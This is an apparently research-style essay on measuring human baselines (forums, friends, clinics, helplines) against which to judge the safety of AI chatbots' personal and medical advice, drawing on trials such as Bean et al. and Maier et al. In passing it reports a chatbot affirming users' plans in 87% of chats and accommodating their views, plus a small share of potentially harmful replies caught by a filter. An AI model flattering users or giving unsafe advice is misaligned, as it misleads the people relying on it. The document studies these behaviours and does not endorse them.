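*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) made this kind of comparison famous, but is now mostly of historical interest. It put 195 questions from r/AskDocs that a verified doctor had answered to the version of ChatGPT available in December 2022. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of their evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

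Many people took this as evidence that ChatGPT gave better advice than doctors. Critics objected that unpaid volunteers typing short replies to strangers don't represent doctors advising their own patients. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, and the evaluators may have favored longer answers. The evaluators were also co-authors of the study and didn't check the answers for accuracy. The study is better evidence of how ChatGPT compares with r/AskDocs, though only for people who got a reply from a doctor there.

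For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole and colleagues (2016) chose 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Seventeen assessors, eight of them doctors, rated whole threads on accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were and how the questioner would probably react. Most of the 78 completed assessments were favourable, and only 3 gave a thread the worst overall rating.

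This suggests that forum advice on familiar illnesses is often decent, at least for people who read the whole thread. It doesn't show that dangerous advice is rare. A thread can get a good overall score even if its first two replies are dangerous, as in the example of the swollen calf. The sample was also small. Even if none of 25 randomly chosen threads had been dangerous, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Anyone who needs to know how often advice on a health forum is unsafe today will probably have to measure it, using recent threads and a definition of serious harm fixed in advance.

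### Deleted posts, silent readers and consent

Forum threads change after people have acted on the advice in them. Moderators remove some dangerous replies, authors delete others, and votes move good answers up the page. A researcher who downloads a thread a year later gets a version that may be close to what later readers see but not to what the asker saw at the time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, like many studies, excluded posts that had been deleted or removed. To measure the advice that askers receive, researchers need to save each thread several times, for example after an hour, a day and a week.

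People who read forums without posting leave even less evidence. They search for a thread that resembles their problem, and may find one about a younger person or a different drug. Advice that was right for the original poster can then be unsafe for the reader. To build a baseline for these readers, an evaluator could enter the AI users' questions into a search engine, open the top forum results, and score how well the replies answer the user's question rather than the original poster's.

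Researchers rarely ask forum members for consent because the posts are public. But someone who described an affair or an infection under a pseudonym may not expect to appear in a dataset, and searching for an exact quotation can lead back to their account. When Cheng and colleagues used one dataset that wasn't public, they got consent from the researchers who had compiled it, but that isn't the same as consent from the people who wrote the posts. They did paraphrase the examples in their main figure, which is a sensible precaution for any study of personal problems.

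Saving threads early makes the consent problem worse, because it preserves words that people later delete. One compromise is to score replies soon after they appear, keep the scores and destroy the text of any reply its author deletes. Other researchers then can't check the scores for deleted replies, so at least two raters should judge each reply before any text is destroyed.

Evaluators could avoid using real people's problems by posting invented ones, much as covert test clients present invented problems in clinics. They could then also measure how long an answer takes and how many questions get none. But this takes up volunteers' time without their agreement, and the thread stays online, where someone who really has the problem described, such as a swollen leg, may find it. Evaluators who do this should get the moderators' permission first, and correct or remove the thread as soon as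 they have recorded the replies.

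## Trials with lay advisers and people's usual sources

Scoring forum replies, recorded calls or case notes shows how good the advice was, but not what the person did with it. Someone can misunderstand an excellent answer, pick the wrong suggestion out of several, or do what they had already planned. A randomised trial can detect this because researchers score the decision made by the person who needed the advice, rather than the advice itself.

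Two trial designs are useful for a human baseline. One pairs some participants with human advisers and others with an AI, then compares the two groups' decisions. The conversations are live, so advisers can ask questions and participants can argue. The other design uses a usual-sources control, a group told to use whatever they would normally consult. They might search the web, ask someone at home or rely on what they already know.

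Pairing participants with a human adviser cleanly measures one source of advice, but the researchers choose that source. A control group that uses its usual sources comes closer to the advice people would get without AI, because the participants choose. The researchers then have to find out which sources participants used, and these may differ from what the same people would use outside a study.

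### Splitting £97 with a charity

Maier and colleagues, who objected to Reddit as a source of human advice, published a trial with live advisers in November 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice by text chat with either GPT-5.5 or another participant, and others had no adviser. The researchers randomly chose which participants became advisers and gave them much the same instructions as the AI. They told everyone truthfully whether they would chat with a person or an AI.

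The trial had 572 participants after exclusions. About 150 of them were advisers, so the results on donations come from about 420 people.

| | GPT-5.5 | Stranger | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser affirmed what the person planned | 87% of chats | 47% of chats | – |
| Adviser challenged it | 0% | 3% | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
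| Average suggestion | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Length of chat | 4.1 minutes | 5.2 minutes | – |
| Trustworthiness, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | – |

Participants also rated the AI as more rational and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. These differences were large, around 0.9 standard deviations. But donations did not differ significantly between any two groups.

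The trial rules out a huge effect on donations, but the advice could still have had an effect that a charity would notice. People advised by the AI gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about £10 less (a third of what the unadvised group gave) to £1 more. For AI compared with human advice, the interval runs from about £8 less to £3 more.

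Before the chat, Maier and colleagues also asked the people with advisers how much they planned to give. By a rough calculation, these plans account for about two thirds of the variation in final donations. The group with no adviser didn't state a plan first, which slightly weakens the comparison because people may stick to a number once they have written it down.

The trial shows why scoring a single answer can mislead. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An evaluator who saw only those answers would have expected it to press people to give everything away. But in the chats, it suggested almost the same amounts as human advisers did. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the views of the people it talked to.

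The gap between 87% and 47% also needs careful interpretation. Human advisers almost never criticised anyone's plan, so about half of them neither affirmed nor challenged it. On Reddit, by contrast, top replies often disagree with the person asking. The scoring also counted implicit affirmation, such as building advice on the person's plan, and an adviser who writes 65 words has little room for that. Some of the AI's extra affirmation probably comes from its replies being eight times as long.

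Despite the researchers' assurance, only 64% of the people advised by a human believed that they had talked to one. The rest may have judged the advice differently because they thought it came from a machine. Everyone advised by the AI knew it was an AI. The main results were the same among those who believed their adviser was human. But people formed that belief during the chat, so this check over-represents the advisers who seemed most human, and the groups it compares are no longer randomly assigned.

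The trial also can't produce an unsafe-advice rate for either adviser, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. This limits its use in a safety argument. The same design would produce such a rate if participants had to decide, say, whether to pay a suspicious invoice.

### From paid strangers to real friends

Strangers recruited on Prolific can reasonably represent strangers on the internet, but not friends. They earn the same fee for 20 words as for 200 and never find out what happened. A friend may know that the person is behind on the rent or tends to regret being generous, and will probably hear about the decision later. The AI's large lead in trustworthiness over a stranger who typed 65 words is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a friend.

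Whether friends flatter more than strangers do is still unknown. Maier and colleagues cite *Do we advise as one likes?* by Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025), a study of "alignment bias", as evidence that people's advice often agrees with the asker's opinion. Evidently both people and chatbots do this, and only a trial with real friends could measure whether friends or chatbots do it more.

To run such a trial, researchers could recruit a sample of AI users and ask each one whom they would most likely turn to with a certain kind of problem. They would then invite that adviser too, and randomise only after both had agreed to take part. If they randomised first, some people assigned to human advice would drop out because their adviser refused, but nobody assigned to AI would drop out for that reason. The groups would then differ in the share of members whose adviser was willing to take part.

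Half of the pairs of friends would discuss the problem however they normally talk, including by phone. In the other pairs, the asker would use the AI and the friend would be paid for being available. A further group advised by strangers would help separate the effect of friendship from the effect of talking to a human. Some friends will quietly consult a chatbot before replying, so the researchers should ask about this afterwards.

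Researchers should keep all participants in their assigned groups, even if the friend doesn't pick up the phone that evening. Unanswered calls are part of relying on a friend, just as they are with a helpline. Researchers should also count the people who couldn't name anyone and those whose friend declined, because the results would not apply to them and the AI may make the most difference to them.

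The friends would know they were in a study and would probably take more trouble than usual, as doctors do with vignettes. Using real quarrels also raises a privacy problem, because they usually involve someone else, such as a husband or a boss, who hasn't agreed to have the quarrel studied. Researchers could use invented cases with known answers to measure unsafe advice, and keep real problems for questions that invented ones can't answer, such as how often friends take the asker's side.

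### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared medical help from LLMs with people's usual sources. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would typically use at home. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, and data collection continued until each of the four groups had 600 responses.

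The scenarios described everyday situations as if they were happening to the participant, who had to decide whether to seek care. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

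The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | About 43% |

The 47% is an estimate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies about 47% if the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time. The 43% is the average for all participants, because the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care.

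The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but the chat logs show that they did so in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answer about a third of the time, so roughly half of the correct suggestions were left out. They had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct.

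Part of the trouble was what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o about suddenly getting "the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek urgent care. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room.

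Testing the models on exam questions or with simulated patients would not have predicted these failures. On some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on related exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient, the simulated patient chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Its success on a given scenario was at best a weak predictor of how real people did on it. Comparing an AI tested with simulated users to real people using search engines would give the AI a considerable advantage.

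### Did the chatbots do worse than Google?

Science News's report that the chatbots had worse results than a Google search is true for naming a condition but not for choosing where to go for help. That choice matters more for safety, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong idea about the cause of their headache will still see a doctor. The scoring of conditions also favored anyone who listed several, since one match was enough.

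The trial found no significant difference in how often people chose the right level of care, but with 600 responses in each group, a chatbot could have been five or six percentage points better or worse than usual sources without the difference being statistically significant. Most people in every group chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, so a model that only matches this poor baseline leaves many people in danger.

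Bean and colleagues' control group used their "usual sources", which for most of them meant using a search engine or going straight to a website they trusted, most often that of the National Health Service. Someone with a real headache might also call their mother or ask a pharmacist, but few people would do that about an invented one during an online task. The control group is therefore a good comparator for users who would have searched the web in a country with a reliable public health website. It doesn't represent users who would have asked a friend or a professional, or asked no one, and these make up much of the mix of alternatives.

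The trial also had no group that worked without help, so it can't show whether the web searches or the chatbots improved on what people would have guessed by themselves.

In the experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety that Tappin reviews, ChatGPT and self-directed web search improved people's accuracy about equally. A more recent British study found the same with better chatbots and more topics, including immigration and climate change.

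Chatbots kept up with search on factual questions but fell behind it in naming illnesses. One likely reason is that a question about the crime rate includes everything needed to answer it, while a medical question depends on facts that only the patient has, and the patient may not know which ones matter. Results from factual questions therefore shouldn't be applied to personal advice.

### Trials with newer models

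Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They may also be better at asking for missing details, and the lack of those details caused much of the loss in value in the study. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by one of the study's authors, reports that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but it gives no figures.

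Much of the testing of newer systems leaves out the user. For instance, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* scores OpenAI's health product on 60 written vignettes. Such tests can reveal dangerous recommendations, but Bean's results show that a system's score on complete vignettes can differ greatly from how well people decide when they use it.

A much larger trial from China does include users. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, its registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, reports that 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and answered without help, then answered again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The first answers provide the missing comparison with no help. Another 33 experienced doctors judged the same cases, so the researchers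 can compare people using AI with people using search and with professionals. The entry lists the trial as completed but contains no results.

Some of its exclusion rules could distort the comparison. The researchers planned to drop anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search group, or under six in the AI group. If hasty people do worse, the stricter limit will make the AI look better. They also planned to drop anyone who answered "don't know". Some of those people will have been careless, but others will have tried the tool and still not known the answer, and a safety evaluation should count them.

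The control group in the Chinese trial was told to use a search engine. Simmich also used a search control in a smaller study, which compared Microsoft Copilot with Google search for finding health-care information in Australia. Assigning everyone in the control group the same tool makes the result easier to interpret than letting them use their usual sources. But it assumes that everyone without the AI would have searched, and it removes the advantage people get from choosing a source they know how to use.

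People's usual sources may now include another chatbot, which shrinks the difference a trial can find. Suppose using a chatbot raises the share of people who decide correctly from 45% to 55%, and 40% of the control group use one anyway. Then 49% of the control group will decide correctly (0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 55%), and the trial will show a gain of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

The smaller figure is right for a post-AI baseline. For a purely human baseline, the researchers have to keep the control group away from AI, by blocking it or at least asking people not to use it. In both cases they should record what each person consulted, so that later readers know what "usual" meant.

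### When the control group also talks to a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has studied whether people act on chatbots' advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

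Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The rate was lower, but still 62%, among people whose problem was very serious. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Friends already know such details, which is another reason to test their advice rather than strangers' advice.

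People can follow advice even if it didn't change their plans. Someone who already meant to see a doctor can truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to see one, so an adviser who mostly agrees with people will score high on this measure. In the donation trial, people found the AI convincing but still gave roughly what they had planned. To measure whether advice changes what people do, researchers need to record people's intentions before the conversation and compare those people with others who got their advice elsewhere.

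Luettgau and colleagues asked whether discussing a personal problem has effects beyond those of a friendly chat, and the hobbies group was a sensible control for that question. They found that discussing a problem lowered well-being for a short time and made no lasting difference. But the comparison would also have shown no lasting difference if both kinds of conversation had been equally helpful or equally harmful. It can't show whether people would have been better off talking to a friend, or not talking to anyone.

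The chatbot evidently gave the control group advice about hobbies, because 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore between advice about problems and advice about hobbies. Whether 75.6% is worrying depends on how often people follow advice from a friend or a doctor about the same problems, and the trial had no group that received such advice.

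In the study, an automated filter checked every AI reply before the participant saw it and replaced any that it judged harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers concluded that 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply without the filter. The true figure could be higher, since they reviewed only the replies that the filter had flagged. To estimate the AI's marginal risk, researchers would also have to apply the same standard to 20 minutes of advice from a human.

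Companies that test their own products often make a similar choice of control. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered through its health app to 5,960 American adults. The trial compared two versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used the chatbot. A developer deciding which version to release needs this comparison, but it doesn't show whether either version is better than writing down some questions without AI.

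### Invented problems, small fees and short follow-up

An invented illness is easier to describe than a real one, because doctors have already picked out the symptoms and put them into clear sentences. But follow-up questions about it are harder to answer. If a chatbot asks whether the pain gets worse when lying down, a real patient can lie down and find out, while a participant can only reread the scenario. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their participants didn't feel the stress and urgency of a frightening symptom. Real fear might make people ask more questions, or go to hospital regardless of the advice they read.

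These effects may not cancel out when researchers compare two groups. A scenario without answers to follow-up questions disadvantages an adviser that asks good ones more than it disadvantages a web page. Scripts for participants should therefore include answers to the questions a competent adviser would ask, as scripts for covert test clients do.

Small flat fees can also encourage carelessness. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 for the whole study, which they could earn fastest by typing one line into the chatbot or glancing at the first search result. Carelessness moves every group's results closer to those of guessing and makes real differences between groups harder to detect. A modest bonus for correct decisions would help, though a large one could make people research a hypothetical illness more thoroughly than they would a real one.

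Paying human advisers is trickier. Maier and colleagues might have got more than 65 words from their advisers by offering a bonus for high ratings, but this would also have rewarded flattery. If there is a correct decision, paying advisers a bonus when the advisee makes it avoids this problem. Otherwise, it is probably best to pay advisers for their time and choose people who volunteer to give advice elsewhere.

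Most of these trials also end as soon as the person has answered, so they measure what people say they would do. Someone who selects "accident and emergency" on a screen might still stay at home if the wait is six hours. People may also get better at using a chatbot with practice, or come to trust it too much, and neither would show up in one session. Luettgau and colleagues followed people up after two to three weeks, and about 95% responded, but the study relied on self-reports.

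Researchers can avoid several of these problems by working with real patients and official records. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers randomly selected 117 of 179 doctors and gave a random subset of those doctors' patients access to a medical chatbot. The experiment included 5,838 completed visits by patients with access and 5,828 by patients without it. The researchers then tracked patients' use of outpatient care from October to December.

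Patients of the other 62 doctors formed an additional control group, with 6,010 visits and no chatbot access. This group is important for a human baseline because seeing patients who have consulted a chatbot may change how doctors treat their other patients. Those other patients would then no longer show what care would have been like without the AI, but the patients of the 62 doctors still would.

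However, the main groups include only completed visits, so they may leave out anyone who skipped the visit because of the chatbot's advice. To measure safety, a trial would have to count patients from the moment they are offered the chatbot and find out what happened to those who never turned up.

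## Correcting biases and combining the sources

An evaluator who has sent test clients to clinics, listened to helpline calls and scored forum replies still has to combine the results into a baseline. The results come from different cases and different people, and some make human advice look safer than it is while others make it look less safe. The evaluator has to correct each result for its bias, then weight it by the share of the AI's users who would otherwise have turned to that source.

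### Which way each method errs

In this table, "too safe" means that the method makes human advice look safer than the advice people really get.

| Method | Likely error | Main reason | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | Too safe | Advisers know it is a test, and good answers cost them nothing | Make covert visits to some of the same advisers |
| Covert test client | Small, in either direction | Testers describe symptoms clearly, but never come back for a second visit | Score plans for follow-up |
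| Recording with consent | Too safe | Advisers take more care, and some clients refuse | Compare recorded days with other days |
| Case notes | Usually too unsafe | Advisers say things they don't write down | Record some of the same appointments |
| Silent monitoring | Too safe | Raters miss dangers nobody mentions, and hear only answered calls | Add failed calls, and test staff on scripted cases |
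| Client survey | Too safe | Unhappy clients drop out | Follow up a random sample, including people who hung up |
| Top-voted forum reply | Usually too safe | Most askers also see worse replies, or get none | Sample what the asker would have seen by a deadline |
| Paid stranger standing in for a friend | Unknown | Strangers make less effort and know less, but may flatter less | Recruit real friends |
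| Usual-sources trial | Unknown | People research an invented problem differently from a real one | Record which sources they used, and reweight |

The table doesn't give the sizes of the biases because they vary too much between settings. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research in low- and middle-income countries, found only a few studies that tried two methods side by side, and these measured such different things that their results are hard to compare. The know-do gap for tuberculosis in rural China was 45 percentage points. But *Vignette Research Methodology* cites a comparison at an adult outpatient clinic in which vignettes came closer than case notes to the results of covert visits.

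The details of a method also affect its bias. According to *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality*, multiple-choice vignettes can hint at the right answer and so overstate real performance, although closed questions have proved accurate in several fields. Case notes are least reliable where clinics keep patchy records, which *Quality of care* associates with settings short of resources. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* mentions research suggesting that the effect of being watched can disappear over time, perhaps as advisers get used to it, which is a reason to record for several weeks and compare the first days with the last.

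The most credible correction is one the evaluator measures locally. Suppose 200 pharmacists answer a vignette, and test clients take the same case to a random 50 of them. If those 50 give unsafe advice in 10% of the vignettes and 30% of the visits, the evaluator can add about 20 percentage points to the vignette rate for the other 150. The correction applies only to that case and that kind of pharmacy.

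### Adjusting for users, difficulty and failed contact

Human advisers' clients differ from the AI's users, so the evaluator has to reweight the results. Statisticians often do this by poststratification, which means estimating a rate for each subgroup and then averaging the rates, weighted by each subgroup's size in the population of interest. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used it in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* to estimate how much of the web contains AI text. They oversampled pages from the best-connected sites, then weighted each combination of language, page length, domain type and connectedness by the number of such pages on the web. An evaluator of advice could define subgroups by topic, urgency and the user's age. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, or supply results for a subgroup that is missing from the data.

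Adjusting for urgency is especially important because a source that handles harder cases will look more dangerous. If 40% of a clinic's patients have urgent problems but only 10% of the AI users who would have gone there do, the evaluator should weight the clinic's results so that urgent cases count for 10%, as with a test set that contains extra urgent cases.

The rate also has to include people who tried a source and got nothing from it. If 80% of a forum's askers get a reply in time, and 25% of those people and 50% of the rest remain exposed to serious harm, the forum's rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30.

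When a gap in the data has no credible correction, it is better to report a range. Suppose researchers try to follow up 200 helpline callers, reach 150 and find that 15 of them remained exposed to serious harm. The rate among all 200 is 7.5% if none of the missing 50 remained exposed, and 32.5% if all of them did. A narrower range requires an assumption about the missing callers, which the evaluator should state.

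Economists report ranges like this when the data don't settle a question. *Identifying the Effects of a Program Offer* (2017) studied Head Start, an American preschool programme for low-income families. It estimated that when parents have no other preschool available, offering a place leads between 85.5% and 91.1% of them to enrol their child. When they do have another option, the main analysis couldn't rule out that the offer persuades nobody. A single figure for all parents would have hidden how little the data show about families with an alternative.

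### The weighted baseline

Once the evaluator has a corrected rate for each alternative, the baseline is a weighted sum:

baseline risk = Σ (sₖ × uₖ)

Here sₖ is the share of the AI's users who would have turned to alternative *k*, which the evaluator can estimate from surveys, withdrawals and experiments. uₖ is the unsafe rate those users would have had with that alternative, including those who would have tried and failed to reach it. The shares must add up to 1, counting "nobody" as an alternative.

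The words "those same users" matter because people who choose a source differ from people who don't. Someone who would have gone to a clinic may have worse symptoms, more money or a better idea of what is wrong than someone who would have asked no one. The clinic's rate for its own patients therefore doesn't show how people who would have asked no one would have fared there. Data on clinic patients also don't show how dangerous it is for those people to go without advice.

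In this invented example, the AI leaves 25% of its users exposed to serious harm. For simplicity, we assume that rate is the same whatever they would have done without the AI.

| Alternative | Share of users | Unsafe rate | Share × rate | AI compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 5 points safer |
| Friends | 25% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 11 points safer |
| Helpline | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 15 points worse |
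| Clinic | 15% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 5 points worse |
| Nobody | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25 points safer |
| **All users** | **100%** | | **0.32** | **7 points safer** |

Compared with this baseline, the AI prevents 70 cases of exposure to serious harm per 1,000 users. But it is 5 percentage points worse for people who would have visited a clinic and 15 points worse for those who would have called the helpline, which adds between 22 and 23 cases among the 250 users in those two groups. More than half of the gains elsewhere are among people who would have asked nobody. The gains outweigh the added cases in the average, but they don't help the people harmed.

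Researchers have found the same pattern in education. *Bounding, an accessible method for estimating principal causal effects, examined and explained* (2017) describes two analyses of Head Start in which the programme mainly benefited children who would otherwise have stayed at home. Children who would have gone to another childcare centre gained much less, presumably because their experience changed less. An evaluator of AI advice should report a result for each alternative. This requires scoring the AI separately on each group's questions, because a single rate of 0.25 could hide a much higher rate for people who would have gone to a clinic.

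### How two weak numbers can change the result

The rate for people who ask nobody is usually the hardest to measure, and in this example it contributes almost a third of the baseline. If the true rate is 0.20 rather than 0.50, perhaps because most of their problems go away, the baseline falls to 0.26 and the AI's advantage falls to 1 point.

Even that may be too favourable to the AI. The forum's rate of 0.30 assumes that askers who get no reply face the same 0.50 risk as people who ask nobody. If their risk is also 0.20, the forum's rate falls to 0.24 and the baseline to about the same, which makes the AI slightly worse than the alternatives. The evaluator should therefore vary every number that depends on an assumption and report where the conclusion reverses. Here the AI is safer on average only if the rate for people without advice is above about 0.23.

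A different mistake would make the AI look much more dangerous than it is. Suppose doctors at the clinic give unsafe advice in only 5% of vignettes, and the evaluator uses 0.05 as the human baseline for everyone. The AI then looks 20 points worse than people instead of 7 points better. Nearly all of this error comes from assuming that every user would have seen a doctor. Using 0.05 for the clinic alone would also be wrong, but it would lower the baseline only from 0.32 to about 0.30.

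### AI-written text on forums and the web

A baseline meant to measure human advice may include text written by AI. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for AI text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They examined only long comments and counted only those their detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. The highest monthly share was about 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers, and forums on suicide and mental health had hardly any. These estimates are deliberately conservative, and the data end before most of the recent growth in AI text.

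The share has risen sharply since then in at least one community. *r/ADHD* (2026) checked 100 posts a year from a forum about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A detector flagged no posts from 2020 to 2023 as wholly or partly written by AI, but it flagged 6% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. With so few posts, the true figure for 2025 could be from 14% to 30%. These were also opening posts, and someone may use AI to tidy up a question even if everyone who answers it writes unaided.

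Replies matter more for a baseline, and the evidence on them is weaker. Ibrahim and Zaki scored 223,775 Reddit comments and found that AI text had not increased more in advice communities than in hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. But this only compares communities, so it doesn't give the share of replies that AI wrote. For two of the four AI models they tested, their detectors could also barely distinguish short AI replies from human ones.

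AI can influence a thread even if people write every word. In the patient forum studied by *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), threads about AI rose from about one every seven months before ChatGPT to more than 17 a month after January 2025. Some members who reply may be reacting to what a chatbot has already told the patient.

For users who would have searched the web, the figures are more recent. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include many small businesses, and 11.6% on the best connected. A user who would have read a small clinic's website was therefore more likely to find AI text than one who would have read a major institution's.

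Evaluators who run a detector on their own sample need to correct for its mistakes. If the detector flags 12% of replies, wrongly flags 2% of human ones and catches 70% of AI ones, the estimated AI share is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 15%. The error rates must come from text similar to the sample. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English.

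### Paid participants who paste in AI answers

Researchers who hire people online to give advice may be paying for a chatbot's advice instead. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and tracked copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific as probable AI users, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The Prolific sample had 50 people, so the true rate there could be from about 2% to 19%. All the Prolific participants, including those flagged, said they hadn't used AI, so asking afterwards isn't enough.

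The survey didn't ask anyone for advice, and live conversation may leave less time for pasting. In the donation trial by Maier and colleagues, many people with a human adviser didn't believe the adviser was human. But only 60% of the advisers believed they were advising a human, so suspicion was common on both sides and doesn't show that anyone used AI.

### Professionals with AI tools

Doctors have taken up AI quickly. In 2025, 25% of 1,005 British family doctors said they used generative AI in their clinical work, according to *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. In January 2026, 52% of 1,004 said so, according to *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). Both figures come from online surveys of volunteers, so they may not represent all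 family doctors.

Much of this use hardly affects the advice, because the most common tasks in 2026 were writing letters and taking notes. Only 28% of the doctors who used AI asked it for possible diagnoses and 27% for treatment options, which in each case is about 14% of all the doctors surveyed. Among the doctors who used AI, 47% of temporary doctors used it for diagnosis, compared with 21% of practice partners, so a patient's chance of getting AI-assisted advice depends on which doctor they see.

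The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81% of doctors using AI, but this includes 9% who weren't sure what AI their practice offered. Of the doctors surveyed, 72% used at least one application, 39% used AI to summarise research, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to help with diagnosis. The 19% is the most relevant figure for an AI user who would otherwise have messaged their doctor.

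None of these percentages is a share of consultations. A doctor who uses AI for diagnosis may do so once a month, and probably for the hardest cases. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany most often described using AI to explore possible diagnoses when a case was unclear. AI may therefore have little effect on a clinic's average advice but a large effect on its advice about difficult cases, where unsafe advice is most likely.

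### Three ways to handle a mixed source

| Approach | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use archives from before December 2022 | How safe was human advice before ChatGPT? | Services and guidelines have changed, and the AI may have trained on the archive |
| Supervise advisers while they work without AI | How well do people advise unaided today? | Advisers know it is a test and may miss tools they normally use |
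| Accept the mixed source | What would users get today without this AI? | The answer changes quickly, and the AI is partly compared with other AI |

Evaluators who want purely human advice from older archives need a strict cutoff before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. *When AI Gives Advice* uses Reddit posts from April 2022 to April 2024, and about two thirds of that period falls after the release. AI probably wrote only a small share of those posts, since detectors found little AI text on Reddit in those years.

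Asking advisers not to use AI may help, but it isn't enough supervision. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none for using it, but the difference from 8% could easily have been chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin suggest recording participants' screens or using the locked-down browsers some universities use for exams, but they tested neither. Bringing advisers into a room, or having them advise by phone while someone watches, would be more secure but more expensive.

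A source that mixes human and AI advice is usually the right comparator for deciding whether users are better off with the AI, because a patient receives the doctor's advice with whatever help the doctor had. But researchers shouldn't use it to compare AI with people, because AI-written replies on a forum can hide a difference between the two, just as chatbot use in a trial's control group can.

An evaluator could try to estimate the human rate from the mixed rate, but this requires knowing both the share of replies that are AI-written and how often those replies are unsafe. People may post only the AI answers they think are sensible, so the AI's usual rate of unsafe answers may not apply to these replies.

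### When a baseline expires

A baseline is out of date when changes since its measurement could plausibly reverse the decision it supports. How long this takes depends on how much safer the AI is than the baseline. In the invented example, if new tools halved the clinic's unsafe rate from 0.20 to 0.10, the baseline would fall only from 0.32 to about 0.31, and the AI would still be safer on average. But if the rate for "nobody" were 0.20 and the AI were only one percentage point safer than the baseline, the same improvement at the clinic would make the AI less safe than the baseline.

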